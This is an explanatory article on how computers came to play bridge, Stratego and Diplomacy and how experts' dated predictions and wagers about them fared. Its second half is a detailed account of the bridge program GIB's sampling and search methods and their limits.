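# Predictions about computers at bridge, Stratego and Diplomacy, and how they turned out

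## How bridge, Stratego and Diplomacy work and what makes them hard

Bridge, Stratego and Diplomacy are games of skill in which players must act without knowing everything that matters. Bridge is a card game for two pairs of partners. Stratego is a board game for two, in which each side hides the ranks of its pieces. Diplomacy is a board game for seven, who negotiate in private and then all move at once. While computers overtook people at checkers, chess and eventually Go, players and programmers continued to list these three among the games that would be hardest for computers, and some gave dates or bet money on their predictions. The programs that have since tested those expectations are GIB and NooK in bridge, DeepNash and Ataraxos in Stratego, and CICERO in Diplomacy.

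Game theorists call this imperfect information. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, the paper that introduced Ataraxos, use the term for interactions in which some participants may hold information that others lack. In chess and Go, which are games of perfect information, both players see the whole position, so the best move is the one that leads to the position of greatest value, though it may be hard to compute. With hidden information, a position has no such fixed value, because the worth of a move depends on what the player would have done with different cards. In poker, for example, a large bet on a strong hand earns more if the player would also have bet with some weak hands, because otherwise an attentive opponent declines to call.

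### Bridge

In bridge, North and South play against East and West, and each player receives 13 of the 52 cards. Play begins with an auction in which the players take turns, starting with the dealer and going clockwise, to bid, pass, double or redouble. Doubling and redoubling raise the stakes. A bid names either a trump suit or no trumps, and a number of tricks from seven to 13, where a trick is a round in which each player plays one card. There are 35 possible bids, and each must outrank the one before, so the auction has to end. The last bid becomes the contract, which commits the side that made it to winning at least that many tricks.

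The cardplay comes next, and *A Planning Approach to Declarer Play in Contract Bridge* (Smith, Nau and Throop, 1996) explains its rules for programmers. The player who first bid the suit of the contract, on the side that won the auction, becomes the declarer. The opponent on the declarer's left leads a card. The declarer's partner, the dummy, then lays all 13 cards face up on the table and makes no more decisions, and the declarer plays both hands. The other two players are the defenders. Everyone must follow the suit led if they can, and the highest card of that suit takes the trick unless somebody plays a trump. The declarer's side earns points for fulfilling the contract, with substantial bonuses for ambitious contracts, and the defenders earn points if it falls short.

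During the auction, each player sees only their own 13 cards, and the other 39 can be divided among the other three players in about 8 × 10^16 ways. Partners may describe their hands to each other only through their calls. The opponents hear every call and may ask what it means. Many calls are in effect codes. Ginsberg's (2001) paper on the bridge program GIB describes a deal from the final of the 2000 computer championship in which South, holding only one diamond, bid three diamonds. By agreement, this was a request for North to name a four-card heart or spade suit. A partner who took the bid literally might have passed, leaving the pair in a very bad contract.

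Once the dummy is on the table and the opening lead is made, the declarer can see 27 cards and has to reason about the other 25, which can lie in about 5.2 million ways. When the same deal was played at the other table, the rival program WBridge was declarer and needed nine tricks at no trumps. The defender sitting East won the first four tricks with diamonds, so WBridge needed all nine that remained, and it had to throw either a club or a heart from the dummy. With all four hands in view, the club is correct because East has no club to lead. If East had held even one, throwing a club would have let the defenders take at least four more tricks. WBridge threw a heart and fell one trick short, but the discard may have been a reasonable precaution for a declarer who could not see East's cards.

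The defenders have a harder task than the declarer in one respect, because each sees the dummy and their own hand but not their partner's, and they have to work together through the cards they choose to play.

### Stratego

Each Stratego player arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10 × 10 board, with the ranks hidden from the opponent. Two lakes in the middle block movement. The movable pieces rank from the Marshal (10), General (9) and Colonels (8) down to the Scouts (2) and one Spy. The six Bombs and the Flag never move. Players take turns moving one piece one square, except that a Scout may move any distance in a straight line.

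A piece that moves onto an enemy piece starts a battle. Both players then learn both ranks, and the weaker piece leaves the board, or both do if they are equal. However, the weaker Spy captures the Marshal if the Spy attacks first. Bombs destroy any attacker except a Miner. Capturing the Flag wins the game, and a player with no legal move loses.

Information can stay hidden for a long time in Stratego. Capturing a middling piece with the General gains material but shows the opponent where the General is, so strong players sometimes decline a free capture. Moving a piece also reveals that it is not a Bomb or the Flag. Players therefore bluff. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DeepNash, distinguishes positive from negative bluffing. In positive bluffing, a player handles a weak piece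 as if it were strong, for example by chasing a Colonel with a Scout. In negative bluffing, a player moves a strong piece as if it were weak and waits for the opponent to attack it.

Writers usually give the size of Stratego as 10^535. Perolat and colleagues describe this number as a count of nodes in the game tree in one place and of possible states in another. Only the first description is right, because a game tree counts a position once for every route to it. Schadd (2011), in *Selective Search in Games of Different Complexity*, puts the number of distinct positions at no more than 10^115 and estimates the size of the tree at 10^452. He based the tree estimate on a database of 4,500 human games, which averaged 318 moves with about 22 choices at each, and 30 captures of unknown pieces with about seven possible outcomes each, giving 22^318 × 7^30. The same formula gives about 10^535 for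 a game of 380 moves, which is roughly the average length according to Popular Science's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*. Changing the assumed length of a game therefore changes the estimate by more than 80 orders of magnitude, so 10^535 is only a rough indication of scale.

The other common figure is 10^66 starting deployments. A player can arrange one army in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways (40 factorial, divided by the factorials of the numbers of identical pieces), which matches the "over 10^33" given by Sokota and colleagues. Squaring this gives about 2 × 10^66, so the 10^66 figure seems to cover both armies, although Perolat and colleagues assign it to each player. At the start, a player has to reason about the opponent's 10^33 possible arrangements. In Texas hold'em poker, an opponent has at most 1,326 possible pairs of cards. The best poker methods reason over every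 hand a player might hold, and Sokota and colleagues point out that the computation this requires grows with the amount of hidden information, which made these methods impractical for Stratego.

A bridge deal is tiny compared with this. Each player can play 13 cards in at most 13! orders, so with all four hands face up, the cardplay can go in at most (13!)^4, or about 1.5 × 10^39, ways, and the rule that players must follow suit eliminates most of them. Multiplying by the 5.2 million possible layouts of the hands hidden from the declarer still gives a total below 10^46, so the size of the cardplay tree is not what made bridge hard for computers. The tree is small enough that a program can sample possible hidden hands and solve each deal as if all the cards were visible, a method called determinization.

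### Diplomacy

Diplomacy opens in 1901 on a map of Europe. Seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) compete for 34 supply centres spread over 75 provinces. Each begins with three or four centres and as many armies or fleets, and gains or loses units as it gains or loses centres. A player who controls 18 centres wins outright. The survivors may instead agree on a draw. Researchers often score unfinished games by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing the result by the sum of all players' squares. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score about 66, 23 and 11 per cent.

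Each turn, the players first talk privately about anything they like. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at the same time. There are no dice. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water (a convoy) or support another unit. Support is central to the game because single units are equally strong and block one another. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives an example. France orders its unit in Paris into Burgundy, and Germany orders a unit there too, so neither gets in. If the French unit in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes the province. But if Italy attacks Marseille from Piedmont in the same turn, the attack cuts the support, and France and Germany block each other again.

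A unit may support the units of any power, including a rival's, which is what makes alliances work. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a study of how Diplomacy players fall out, explains that a lone player seldom has enough units to get far without an ally. But only one power can win outright, and the rules don't enforce promises. Italy may promise to leave Marseille alone and write the attack anyway, and France will find out when everyone reads the orders. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for language models, describes players who must persuade others that they are trustworthy while planning to turn on them.

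Diplomacy differs from bridge and Stratego in that all seven players can see every unit and centre at all times. But a player does not know what the others intend, what orders they are writing or what they have told each other in private. The simultaneous orders alone make this a game of imperfect information, and *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) notes that good play may have to be partly random so that opponents cannot predict it.

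Players call the messages "press". Full-press Diplomacy allows free private negotiation, public press allows only announcements that everybody reads, and no-press Diplomacy allows no messages. Players in no-press games can still communicate through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) lists signals such as supporting someone's unit unasked to offer an alliance, or ordering a convoy to Switzerland to propose a draw. Researchers worked on the no-press version first, and even that is hard because there are so many possible moves. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), a unit has 26 valid orders on average and a player may command up to 17 units. One player late in the game may therefore face something like 26^17, or about 10^24, combinations of orders in a single turn, which is too many for a program to list or compare.

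### What an equilibrium guarantees

The theory behind most of these programs uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. A standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. If the matching player shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the opponent can show tails every time and gain an average of 0.2 pennies a round. If both players show heads half the time, neither can do better by changing.

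In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against any opponent. Suppose the strategy earns the player v on average when the opponent plays the matching one. By definition, the opponent cannot gain by switching to another strategy, and because the two scores sum to zero, the player still earns at least v on average. The player doesn't need to know who the opponent is or how they think. For Stratego, this means that a perfect equilibrium player would win at least half its games over the long run, as Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) put it in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*. This counts a draw as half a win and assumes that each side moves first equally often.

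An equilibrium strategy guarantees only a minimum result. In matching pennies, it breaks even against an opponent who shows heads every time, while a player who noticed the pattern would win consistently. The guarantee also applies only to an exact equilibrium, and programs for large games only approximate one. Measuring how far a strategy falls short requires finding the best possible reply to it, which Perolat and colleagues say is intractable in Stratego. Opponents therefore have to test a Stratego program's resistance to exploitation by playing against it.

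Programs usually look for equilibria through self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves and shift towards the decisions that led to wins. With hidden information, their strategies can cycle without settling. If one copy shows heads too often, the other learns to exploit this, the first adjusts, and the process repeats. Much of the work on Stratego aimed to reduce this cycling.

With more than two players, following an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player, even if the game is zero-sum overall. In one such game, three players each secretly point at one of the others. If two point at each other, they each win 1 and the third loses 2; otherwise nobody scores. A and B pointing at each other is an equilibrium, since no one gains by changing alone. So is B and C pointing at each other. If A follows the first equilibrium and points at B, while B and C follow the second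 and point at each other, A loses 2. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can hurt a player only by gaining, and can't gain by abandoning the equilibrium. Here B can hurt A by pointing at C instead, and loses nothing as long as C points back.

Diplomacy has seven players and depends on such arrangements. By design, a player is unlikely to win without help, and two neighbours who stop fighting may both gain at the expense of a third. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* separates this difficulty from the game's size by using a two-player version, France against Austria, with the same map and rules. The guarantee applies again in this version, but the number of possible orders is still astronomical.

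Bridge raises a different problem because partners have to share a plan. The two-player argument would cover the contest between the pairs if each partnership acted as one player, but it is made up of two people who must interpret each other's bids. A bid of three diamonds may ask for a four-card major suit under one bidding system and show a hand full of diamonds under another, and either system can be part of an equilibrium if both partners use it. A player can't tell from the definition of an equilibrium which system an unfamiliar partner has in mind. Self-play doesn't solve this either, because a program trained with copies of itself has only had partners who share its habits.

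### Measuring strength and grading forecasts

Good cards are a large advantage in bridge, so serious matches compare results on the same cards. A team has two pairs, one sitting North-South at the first table and the other sitting East-West at the second, where the same cards are dealt. In the championship deal above, WBridge failed at no trumps against GIB at one table, and GIB made four spades with the North-South cards at the other. A team adds its results from the two tables and converts the total into International Match Points, or IMPs, on a scale that shrinks large differences so that one freak deal does not settle a match.

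Luck still has a large effect on results under this procedure. Ginsberg gives a standard deviation of about 5.5 IMPs on a single deal. An expert is about 1.5 IMPs a deal better than an average club player, and the strongest players are about 0.5 IMPs a deal better than the expert. Over n deals, the average result has a standard error of 5.5/√n. A common threshold for taking a difference seriously is two standard errors, which a true edge of 0.5 IMPs reaches after n = (2 × 5.5 / 0.5)^2 = 484 deals. Even then, the better side would clear the threshold only about half the time, because its measured average is as likely to fall below its true edge as above it. By the same formula, the gap between club player and expert needs about 54 deals.

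A match of 64 deals, the scheduled length of that championship final, is therefore far too short to separate an expert from the best in the world. The stronger side expects to lead by 32 IMPs, but the standard deviation over 64 deals is 44, so it would lose nearly one match in four. Ginsberg takes this into account when he reports his program's results, describing a win by 84 IMPs over 48 deals as an event of 2.2 standard deviations. Results in the other two games are noisy too. Strong Stratego play requires a good deal of randomness, so competent players beat top players more often than they do at chess, as Sokota and colleagues observe. A player's result at Diplomacy depends on six other people.

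A dated prediction gives an outcome and a time. Ginsberg reports that in 1997 the computer scientist Chip Martel expected GIB to be the best bridge player in the world in about 2003, which anyone could check in 2003, given enough deals. A wager adds a stake and, if properly drafted, terms that decide who pays. A remark that a game is hard, or that programs play it badly, has no date on which it comes true or false. Bob Hamman, a seven-time world champion, said of bridge programs in 1994 that "They would have to improve to be hopeless." This was harsh but not far off, since Smith and colleagues wrote two years later that a reasonably advanced novice could beat most of them. Hamman made no claim about future programs, so it would be unfair to mark him wrong for what programs could do in 2004.

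## Predictions and a wager about bridge, 1984 to 2002

### A forecast for 1994

Ten years before Hamman's remark, David Levy had set a date by which computers would play bridge well. Levy's company in London wrote game programs. In 1968 he had bet that no program would beat him in a chess match within ten years, and he won the bet in August 1978 by defeating the strongest challenger, a program from Northwestern University. In *The intelligent gamer*, Levy (1984) made four new predictions, to come true by the 20th anniversary issue of the magazine *Creative Computing*. The article appeared in November 1984 and covered the decade since 1974, so the deadline for the predictions was about November 1994.

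Levy predicted that a program would play bridge "as well as a strong club player", and that no program would play Go above beginner level. He also expected a program to have won a tournament chess game against a grandmaster. He thought that fewer than 1 per cent of personal computer owners would be able to beat the strongest home-computer programs at their favourite game of skill.

The chess prediction came true before the end of the 1980s, and checking the last one would take a survey of computer owners. The bridge prediction failed. In July 1994, four months before Levy's deadline, the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis completed his doctoral thesis, *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, in which he rated the best bridge programs as amateurs at most (Allis, 1994). An amateur could still be a strong club player, but Smith and colleagues' low opinion of bridge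 programs in 1996 makes that reading unlikely. In 1998, according to Alvin Levy in *The Baron Barclay/OKbridge World Computer Bridge Championships II*, published reviews still put the best programs on the market no higher than intermediate level.

Allis rated the strongest Go programs of 1994 at about 8 to 10 kyu. Kyu are the grades below the expert "dan" grades, and a lower number is better. He described the programs as playing at the level of a weak club player, slightly above a beginner, but he thought a novice could learn to beat them after a few hundred games. David Levy was therefore too optimistic about bridge and, if we read him literally, a little too pessimistic about Go.

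By 1989 Levy was even more hopeful. According to Allis, he predicted that programmers could build a bridge program of world-champion strength with that year's technology, using brute-force search, in which a computer works through the possible plays exhaustively. Allis replied in 1994 that exhaustive search had succeeded only on deals with all four hands visible and on problems confined to a single suit. The lack of a champion program five years after Levy's prediction was evidence against it but did not refute it, because he had claimed only that such a program was possible.

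### The strength tables for 2000 and 2010

The next forecast came from the second Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game programs held in London in August 1990. *Which games will survive?* (Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg, 1991) predicted how well computers would play each of the Olympiad's games in 2000, sorting the games into five classes: solved, over champion, world champion, grand master and amateur. *Games solved* (Hsu, 2013), a set of lecture slides on these forecasts, defines "over champion" as definitely better than the best human, "world champion" as equal to the best human, and "grand master" as able to beat most human players.

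Allis and his co-authors put bridge in the grand master class and Go in the amateur class. When Allis reprinted the table in his thesis, he wrote that a Go program with any dan grade in 2000, even an amateur one, would exceed his expectations. He had become less sure about bridge and called the grand master entry "somewhat optimistic". With what he knew in 1994, he would have preferred a master class for bridge, but the table had no class between amateur and grand master, so he and his colleagues had chosen the higher one.

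Allis's doubts mostly concerned the bidding. To teach a computer a bidding system, programmers had to specify which hands suited each bid, which was slow work. Nobody had worked out how a program could interpret opponents who used a very different system, and programs made little use of the auction once the cardplay began. Allis observed that human novices have the same difficulties and overcome them with practice. In Go, a player has about 250 possible moves each turn, and people manage by recognising good and bad patterns of stones. Chess programs could partly make up for lacking such knowledge by searching further ahead, but Go programs could not. Allis attributed the trouble in both bridge and Go to programs' failure to learn from experience.

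He therefore expected humans to stay ahead at both games for at least another decade, and perhaps much longer. This is consistent with the grand master entry for bridge, because a program can beat most players and still lose to the experts.

The rest of the 1990 table turned out fairly well. It put chess in the world champion class and Othello in the over champion class. Hsu records that Deep Blue beat the human chess champion in 1997 and that Logistello beat the Othello champion by six games to nil that year. Awari, an African board game that the forecasters expected to be solved by 2000, was solved in 2002. Their Go entry was correct, since Hsu dates the first program to reach even amateur 1 dan strength to 2010. Whether the bridge entry was correct depends on how strictly "grandmaster" is defined. By 2000 GIB was probably good enough to beat most people who play bridge, but it played the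 cards much better than it bid and was not a grandmaster in the chess sense.

Jaap van den Herik repeated the exercise with Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van Rijswijck in *Games Solved: Now and in the Future* (2002). Hsu reproduces their table for 2010. They again put bridge in the grand master class, now alongside shogi (Japanese chess). They put Go in the world champion class on a 9 × 9 board, but left the full 19 × 19 game in the amateur class. Hsu's figure of amateur 1 dan for 2010 fits their forecast for full-size Go. Their bridge forecast also looks reasonable on the loose definition. In the *Spectator* column *Bridge*, Gross (2017) judged that computers were still not world-class but were not far off.

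### Go overtakes bridge

These forecasters all expected bridge programs to be closer to good human players than Go programs were, and for 2000 and 2010 they were probably right. Anyone who assumed that this ranking would hold would have expected programs to beat the bridge champions before the Go champions. A 2001 survey of computer games came close to saying so. It described GIB as well on its way to world class and predicted that a world-championship Go program would take many decades.

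It took 15 years. According to Hsu's slides, Go programs improved from amateur 1 dan in 2010 to amateur 3 dan in 2011. In March 2012 the program Zen won two games against a professional of the highest grade, 9 dan, with a head start of five stones in one and four in the other. AlphaGo, from the Google company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol with no head start in March 2016, and beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. IMP's *Silicon versus carbon* (2023), an article for bridge players, begins with Ke Jie's defeat and has the question "is bridge next?" in its title.

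Even if the tables correctly predicted the level of play in both games in 2000 and 2010, they could still be a poor guide to which game's human champions would lose first. Each table gave levels for a single year, with no rate of improvement, and from 2010 Go programs improved much faster than their earlier record suggested.

### Remarks without a deadline

Some other opinions on bridge programs are harder to grade because they describe the programs of the time rather than predict anything. Hamman's joke was about the programs of 1994. Bill Gates, who plays bridge, is often quoted as calling it one of the last games in which the computer is not better. The quotation usually appears without a date or occasion.

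By the summer of 1997, the mood was more hopeful. Science News (1997) reported on an event at an artificial intelligence conference that brought together leading programs for backgammon, bridge, checkers, chess, Go, Othello and Scrabble. Ginsberg, who organised it, said that ten years earlier no computer had been close to championship level at any of these games, and that computers now had an advantage over people in several.

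Alvin Levy, who had started an annual world championship for bridge programs that same summer, was more specific. After the second championship, in Chicago in July 1998, he asked whether bridge would soon have an equivalent of Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. He thought that "expert play may still be a few years off". "Expert" and "a few years" are too vague to grade firmly. Programs kept improving after 1998, but if he meant a victory over the world's best players, Gross's judgement shows that "a few years" was much too short.

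Levy reported that during the same week, a team of junior players beat a team of two program pairs, Micro Bridge and Q-plus Bridge, by 23 IMPs to 7 over 12 deals. The 16-IMP margin is less than one standard deviation for a match of that length, which is about 19 IMPs on Ginsberg's figures, so the score alone is weak evidence of which team was stronger.

In a more informative deal, Q-plus Bridge was declarer with diamonds as trumps, and trumped a spade with the king. The junior who played next had no spades left and held the queen and two small diamonds. He played a small diamond under the king, though he could have thrown a useless card from another suit. Only two diamonds were now missing, the queen and one other. If each defender held one, playing the ace would bring down the queen, and Q-plus Bridge played for that. The junior held both, and the contract failed. Levy pointed out that the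 deception might have worked on a person too, since few players would expect somebody with three trumps to throw one away.

### Zia Mahmood's million pounds

Wignail's column *Can computers play bridge?*, published in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* on 30 May 1989, reported an offer by Zia Mahmood to pay £1 million out of his own pocket if somebody built a bridge-playing computer good enough to defeat him. Mahmood, a champion from Pakistan whom many considered the best player in the world, had made the offer in an interview with a British Sunday newspaper, in high spirits after winning a substantial prize in a televised game.

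Later writers often date the offer to Mahmood's book *Bridge My Way*, published in 1992, and Gross's phrase "twenty-five years ago" points to the same year. Wignail's column shows that the offer was at least three years older. Accounts of the terms also differ. In Wignail's account, the computer had to beat Mahmood. According to Tech Monitor, he made the offer on the BBC television programme *International Bridge Cruise*, and a program had to beat him and his partner. Gross describes a bet that computers could never beat any team of Mahmood's choosing. This would have been much safer for Mahmood, who could have recruited the best players in the world. He may have repeated the offer several times on different terms, which would explain the conflicting dates and conditions.

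Few people in 1989 thought he was risking much. Tech Monitor described the best programs as scarcely a match for an average club player. It called this surprising, because so much of bridge can be reduced to rules, which the expert systems of the time used. But it described the judgement and psychology of the game as nearly impossible to reproduce on a computer.

Derek Rimington, an English bridge expert and computer programmer, was less sure that the money was safe. He gave a computer some of the deals from the televised game, and Wignail describes three of them. On one, Mahmood and a partner he did not know well had bid to make 12 tricks with spades as trumps and fell one short. The computer, bidding both hands, chose diamonds instead, where 12 tricks were easy. On another, a human defender had played the ace of trumps too early, which allowed a doubled contract to make. The computer held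 the ace back and defeated it. On the third, the English international Tony Forrester had made ten tricks by deliberately losing the first two rounds of clubs. The computer missed this play, but when it bid the same cards it stopped in a contract with nine certain tricks.

This was weak evidence that a computer could beat Mahmood. Three deals are far too few, and a computer that bids both hands has a partner that understands every bid exactly as intended. Rimington advised Mahmood never to let one computer play both the East and West hands, in case its programmer had arranged for it to look at its partner's hand. He warned that even two separate machines might communicate by laser, short-wave radio or X-rays.

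None of these accounts includes the number of deals in the match, which would have greatly affected a program's chances. On Ginsberg's figures, an average club player is about 2 IMPs a deal weaker than the best players. Over 24 deals, a program of that standard would lose by 48 IMPs on average, with a standard deviation of about 27 (5.5 × √24), so it would win roughly four times in 100 by luck. Each such match would have cost Mahmood nearly £40,000 on average. Since the offer was open to anybody, if 20 challengers had brought such programs, there would have been a better than even chance that at least one of them won. Over 484 deals, the same program would lose by 968 IMPs on average, with a standard deviation of 121, and would have practically no chance of winning.

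Mahmood withdrew the offer. The usual account is that he did so in 1996 because of GIB. Gross supports the date, placing the withdrawal four years after the bet, but she doesn't name GIB. She says only that programs were already exceeding expectations and that nobody knew how fast they would progress.

The date and the reason do not fit together well. GIB entered its first serious tournament in July 1997, at the first of Alvin Levy's championships, which Bridge Baron won. GIB took the title a year later. Robson (1998), in *Last chance*, a bridge column in *The Spectator*, did not call it "currently the world's best computer bridge program" until November 1998. In 1996, GIB had no tournament results that could have worried Mahmood. Ginsberg was already publishing research on computer bridge that year, so Mahmood may have heard about the work or seen a demonstration, but he would have been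 reacting to the program's potential before it had beaten anyone of note.

In another version, Mahmood withdrew the offer after a short exhibition match in July 1998, in which he and Michael Rosenberg only narrowly beat GIB. This version fits the known dates better. If he withdrew in 1996, his reason was probably a more general worry about the progress of computers rather than GIB.

Nobody won the money. Mahmood's withdrawal of the offer does not show that he expected programs to overtake him soon, because an open offer with no fixed match length was risky even against weaker opponents. If Gross was right that programs were still short of world class in 2017, Mahmood could have left the offer open for another two decades, provided he insisted on a long enough match.

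## The bridge program GIB and the limits of its method

Matthew Ginsberg, a computer scientist at the University of Oregon and a strong bridge player, wrote GIB, the program that supposedly led Mahmood to withdraw his offer. The name stood for "Goren in a Box", after the bridge teacher Charles Goren. GIB chose its cards by searching through the possible plays, while earlier programs were designed to imitate human players. It played so much better that by 2001, according to Ginsberg, every competitive bridge program had switched to search.

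### Programs that imitated human players

Bridge players learn named techniques. In a finesse, the declarer tries to win a trick with a card that a missing higher card could beat, by leading so that the opponent who may hold the higher card must play first. In a squeeze, the declarer plays winning cards until a defender has to discard a valuable card. Until 1997, programmers generally tried to write such techniques into their programs, which then looked for the one that fitted the deal.

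A good declarer has to prepare techniques such as the squeeze as well as recognise them. Python, an expert system from 1990, could only recognise a squeeze once the cards were in position. Bridge Baron, by Smith and colleagues, assembled whole plans from human techniques. Ginsberg puts the gain from this approach at about a third of an IMP per deal, compared with the 1.5 IMPs that separate an average club player from an expert. He estimated that the strongest programs other than GIB were still slightly weaker than the average club player. Chess programs that copied human methods had also done badly.

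### Dealing out the hidden cards

David Levy had proposed an alternative in his 1989 paper *The Million Pound Bridge Program*. A program could deal the unseen cards at random many times, work out the best play for each deal as if all the cards were visible, and choose the play that did best on average. Ginsberg credits Levy with the idea and says no serious playing program had used it before GIB.

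Bridge players call a deal with all four hands visible a double-dummy problem, and solving one is called double-dummy analysis. Levy's proposal was a form of determinization. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave say such methods are attractive because they quickly estimate the value of each action in games with too many hidden possibilities to search directly.

GIB first turned the auction into constraints on each hand, such as the number of cards in a suit, and dealt random hands that met them. It then ran its own bidding rules on these hands and discarded any deal in which the players would have bid differently. Next, it solved every remaining deal once for each card it could legally play, to find the score that card would produce. It chose the card with the highest total score over all the sampled deals, usually 50 of them.

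GIB also gave more weight to deals that fitted the play so far. Suppose that West plays a low spade, and that a West with the king ought to have played it 80 per cent of the time. If West was as likely as not to have the king, and makes no mistakes, the chance that West has it falls from a half to a sixth. (Ginsberg gives the odds against the king as four to one, but on these assumptions they are five to one.)

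All this depended on solving deals quickly. A player has on average about four legal cards to choose from, so a full deal can be played in roughly 4^52, or 2 × 10^31, ways. *Monte Carlo Methods* (Ginsberg, 2000), an article for programmers, explained that the standard shortcuts from chess programming reduced the effective number of choices from four to about 1.7, which still leaves around 10^12 positions.

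Ginsberg's main addition was partition search. Chess programs store each position they have solved, in case another order of moves leads back to it. GIB stored one result for a whole set of positions. Bridge writers often print an x for a small card whose exact rank doesn't matter, and GIB did something similar, but first proved that the rank made no difference. If its analysis of an ending showed that only the ace, king and queen of spades won tricks by their rank, the result also held for every ending that differed only in the lower cards. Ginsberg fitted a curve to results from 1,000 random deals. By that curve, a search that took a million positions with conventional methods took about 57,000 with partition search. With other refinements, GIB could solve a full 52-card deal in one second, searching about 18,000 positions.

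### Strategy fusion

Averaging over solved deals goes wrong when the declarer has to guess. Cazenave and Ventos (2019), in *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge*, give an example in which the declarer and dummy have nine certain tricks in hearts, diamonds and clubs. In spades, the dummy has the king, jack, ten and seven, the declarer has the ace, nine, eight and six, and a defender has the queen. If West has it, the declarer can lead a spade from hand and, when West plays low, win the trick with the dummy's jack. If East has it, the declarer can lead the jack from the dummy and play low from hand unless East plays the queen. The right choice wins all four spade tricks, for 13 in total, but the wrong one loses a trick to the queen, so a contract to win every trick succeeds about half the time.

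Double-dummy analysis, however, counts 13 tricks in every sampled deal, because the solver is given the East and West cards and so always picks the correct finesse. The average is therefore 13 no matter how many deals are sampled, and the contract looks certain. A program that relies on this figure in the auction will bid too high.

Researchers call this error strategy fusion. The program has combined one strategy for the deals where West has the queen with another for the deals where East has it, but a declarer who cannot tell these deals apart must play the same way in both. Ian Frank and David Basin had studied the underlying search problem in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996), a paper on bridge cardplay.

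During the play, strategy fusion makes it look attractive to postpone a guess. Ginsberg imagines a declarer with four plans, only one of which is sure to make the contract:

| Plan | Success rate from averaging | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Play West for the queen now | 50% | 50% |
| Play East for the queen now | 50% | 50% |
| Decide later | 100% | 50% |
| Use a line that works wherever the queen is | 100% | 100% |

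GIB rated the last two plans as equal and chose between them at random, so it would make the contract only three times in four. If the best real alternative worked 80 per cent of the time, GIB would always choose to decide later, and would succeed only half the time.

For the same reason, GIB never made a play to gather information. In Cazenave and Ventos's example, a good human declarer would play the nine winners in the other suits first and watch what the defenders threw away. If this showed that West had started with three spades and East with two, West would hold the queen three times in five. Averaging assigns no value to this information because the queen's position is already known in every sampled deal. GIB sometimes gained useful information by accident when it put off a guess.

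Cazenave and Ventos also describe a subtler error, non-locality, in which the best play at one point depends on what the defenders could have done elsewhere. Suppose the missing cards can lie in three equally likely ways. After one reply by the defenders, the declarer can choose a play that wins in the first layout or one that wins in the other two. The second looks better to a program that examines only the current position. But the defenders had another reply that would have beaten the contract in the second and third layouts. If they know the cards, they would have used it in those layouts, so the first layout must be the real one.

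### Ginsberg's remedy

Ginsberg instead looked for one plan that would work across as many of the sampled deals as possible. He calls a set of deals achievable if a single plan, followed without knowing which deal is the real one, wins in all of them. Postponing the decision no longer looks certain to win, because no single plan wins for both positions of the queen.

He could compute the best such plan exactly only near the end of a deal. With 32 cards left it took about a minute, and each extra card multiplied the time by about 100. For full deals, GIB built up a set one deal at a time, keeping each new deal only if some plan could still win in all of them. The resulting plan depended on the order of the deals. If West had the queen in one of six sampled deals and East had it in the other five, and GIB began with the West deal, it would end up with a plan that won only in that deal. GIB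 therefore moved the excluded deals to the front and tried again, which in this case would produce a plan that won in five.

The improvement was large on prepared problems. Ginsberg tested GIB on Bridge Master, a commercial set of 180 declarer problems by the Canadian international Fred Gitelman. Bridge Master rearranges the defenders' cards where necessary so that a wrong line of play fails. Ginsberg also used the deals from two par contests, in which experts play prepared hands. He counted a solution as correct unless another was clearly better.

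| Problems | Number | Bridge Baron 6 | GIB with averaging | GIB with achievable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Master | 180 | 33 | 100 | 163 |
| 1998 par contest | 12 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| 1990 par contest | 18 | 0 | 8 | 14 |

In ordinary play the gain was only about 0.1 IMPs a deal. Averaging fails on deals in which the declarer must combine several chances. Problem-setters like such deals, but most deals are not of this kind. An edge of 0.1 IMPs is also very hard to measure. The formula that gave 484 deals for an edge of 0.5 gives about 12,100 for an edge of 0.1.

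The remedy also assumed that the defenders knew where every card was, so GIB still could not plan to deceive them. The search could miss the best set, and the sample could be unrepresentative. Ginsberg used the new method only for the declarer and kept plain averaging for GIB's defence, because defenders usually know more about the hidden hands.

### How strong GIB was

Ginsberg was already calling GIB "the first expert-level computer bridge player" when Peterson (1997) interviewed him for *Silicon Champions of the Game*. In 2001 he wrote that people believed it was of "approximately expert caliber". The evidence that GIB played at that level is much better for its cardplay than for its bidding.

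The par contest at the 1998 world championships in Lille tested declarer play alone. Robson, who took part, explains that each competitor sat at a computer terminal showing the auction and the hands of declarer and dummy, and had to find a way to make 12 very difficult contracts. The Swiss expert Pietro Bernasconi had spent years composing the deals. GIB faced 34 of the world's best card players by Ginsberg's count, or 35 by Robson's. It led at halfway and finished 12th. The scoring favoured it slightly, since human players lost a few points for slow play and GIB took only about ten minutes a deal.

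This was an impressive result for a version of GIB that still relied on averaging. The test had only twelve problems, but they were chosen to separate good declarers from very good ones, so each was more informative than an ordinary deal. The format was awkward for GIB because some of the contracts could succeed only if the missing cards lay in an unlikely way. GIB used a sample of 500 deals in Lille, and a sample of that size will miss a layout with a one in 1,000 chance about 60 per cent of the time.

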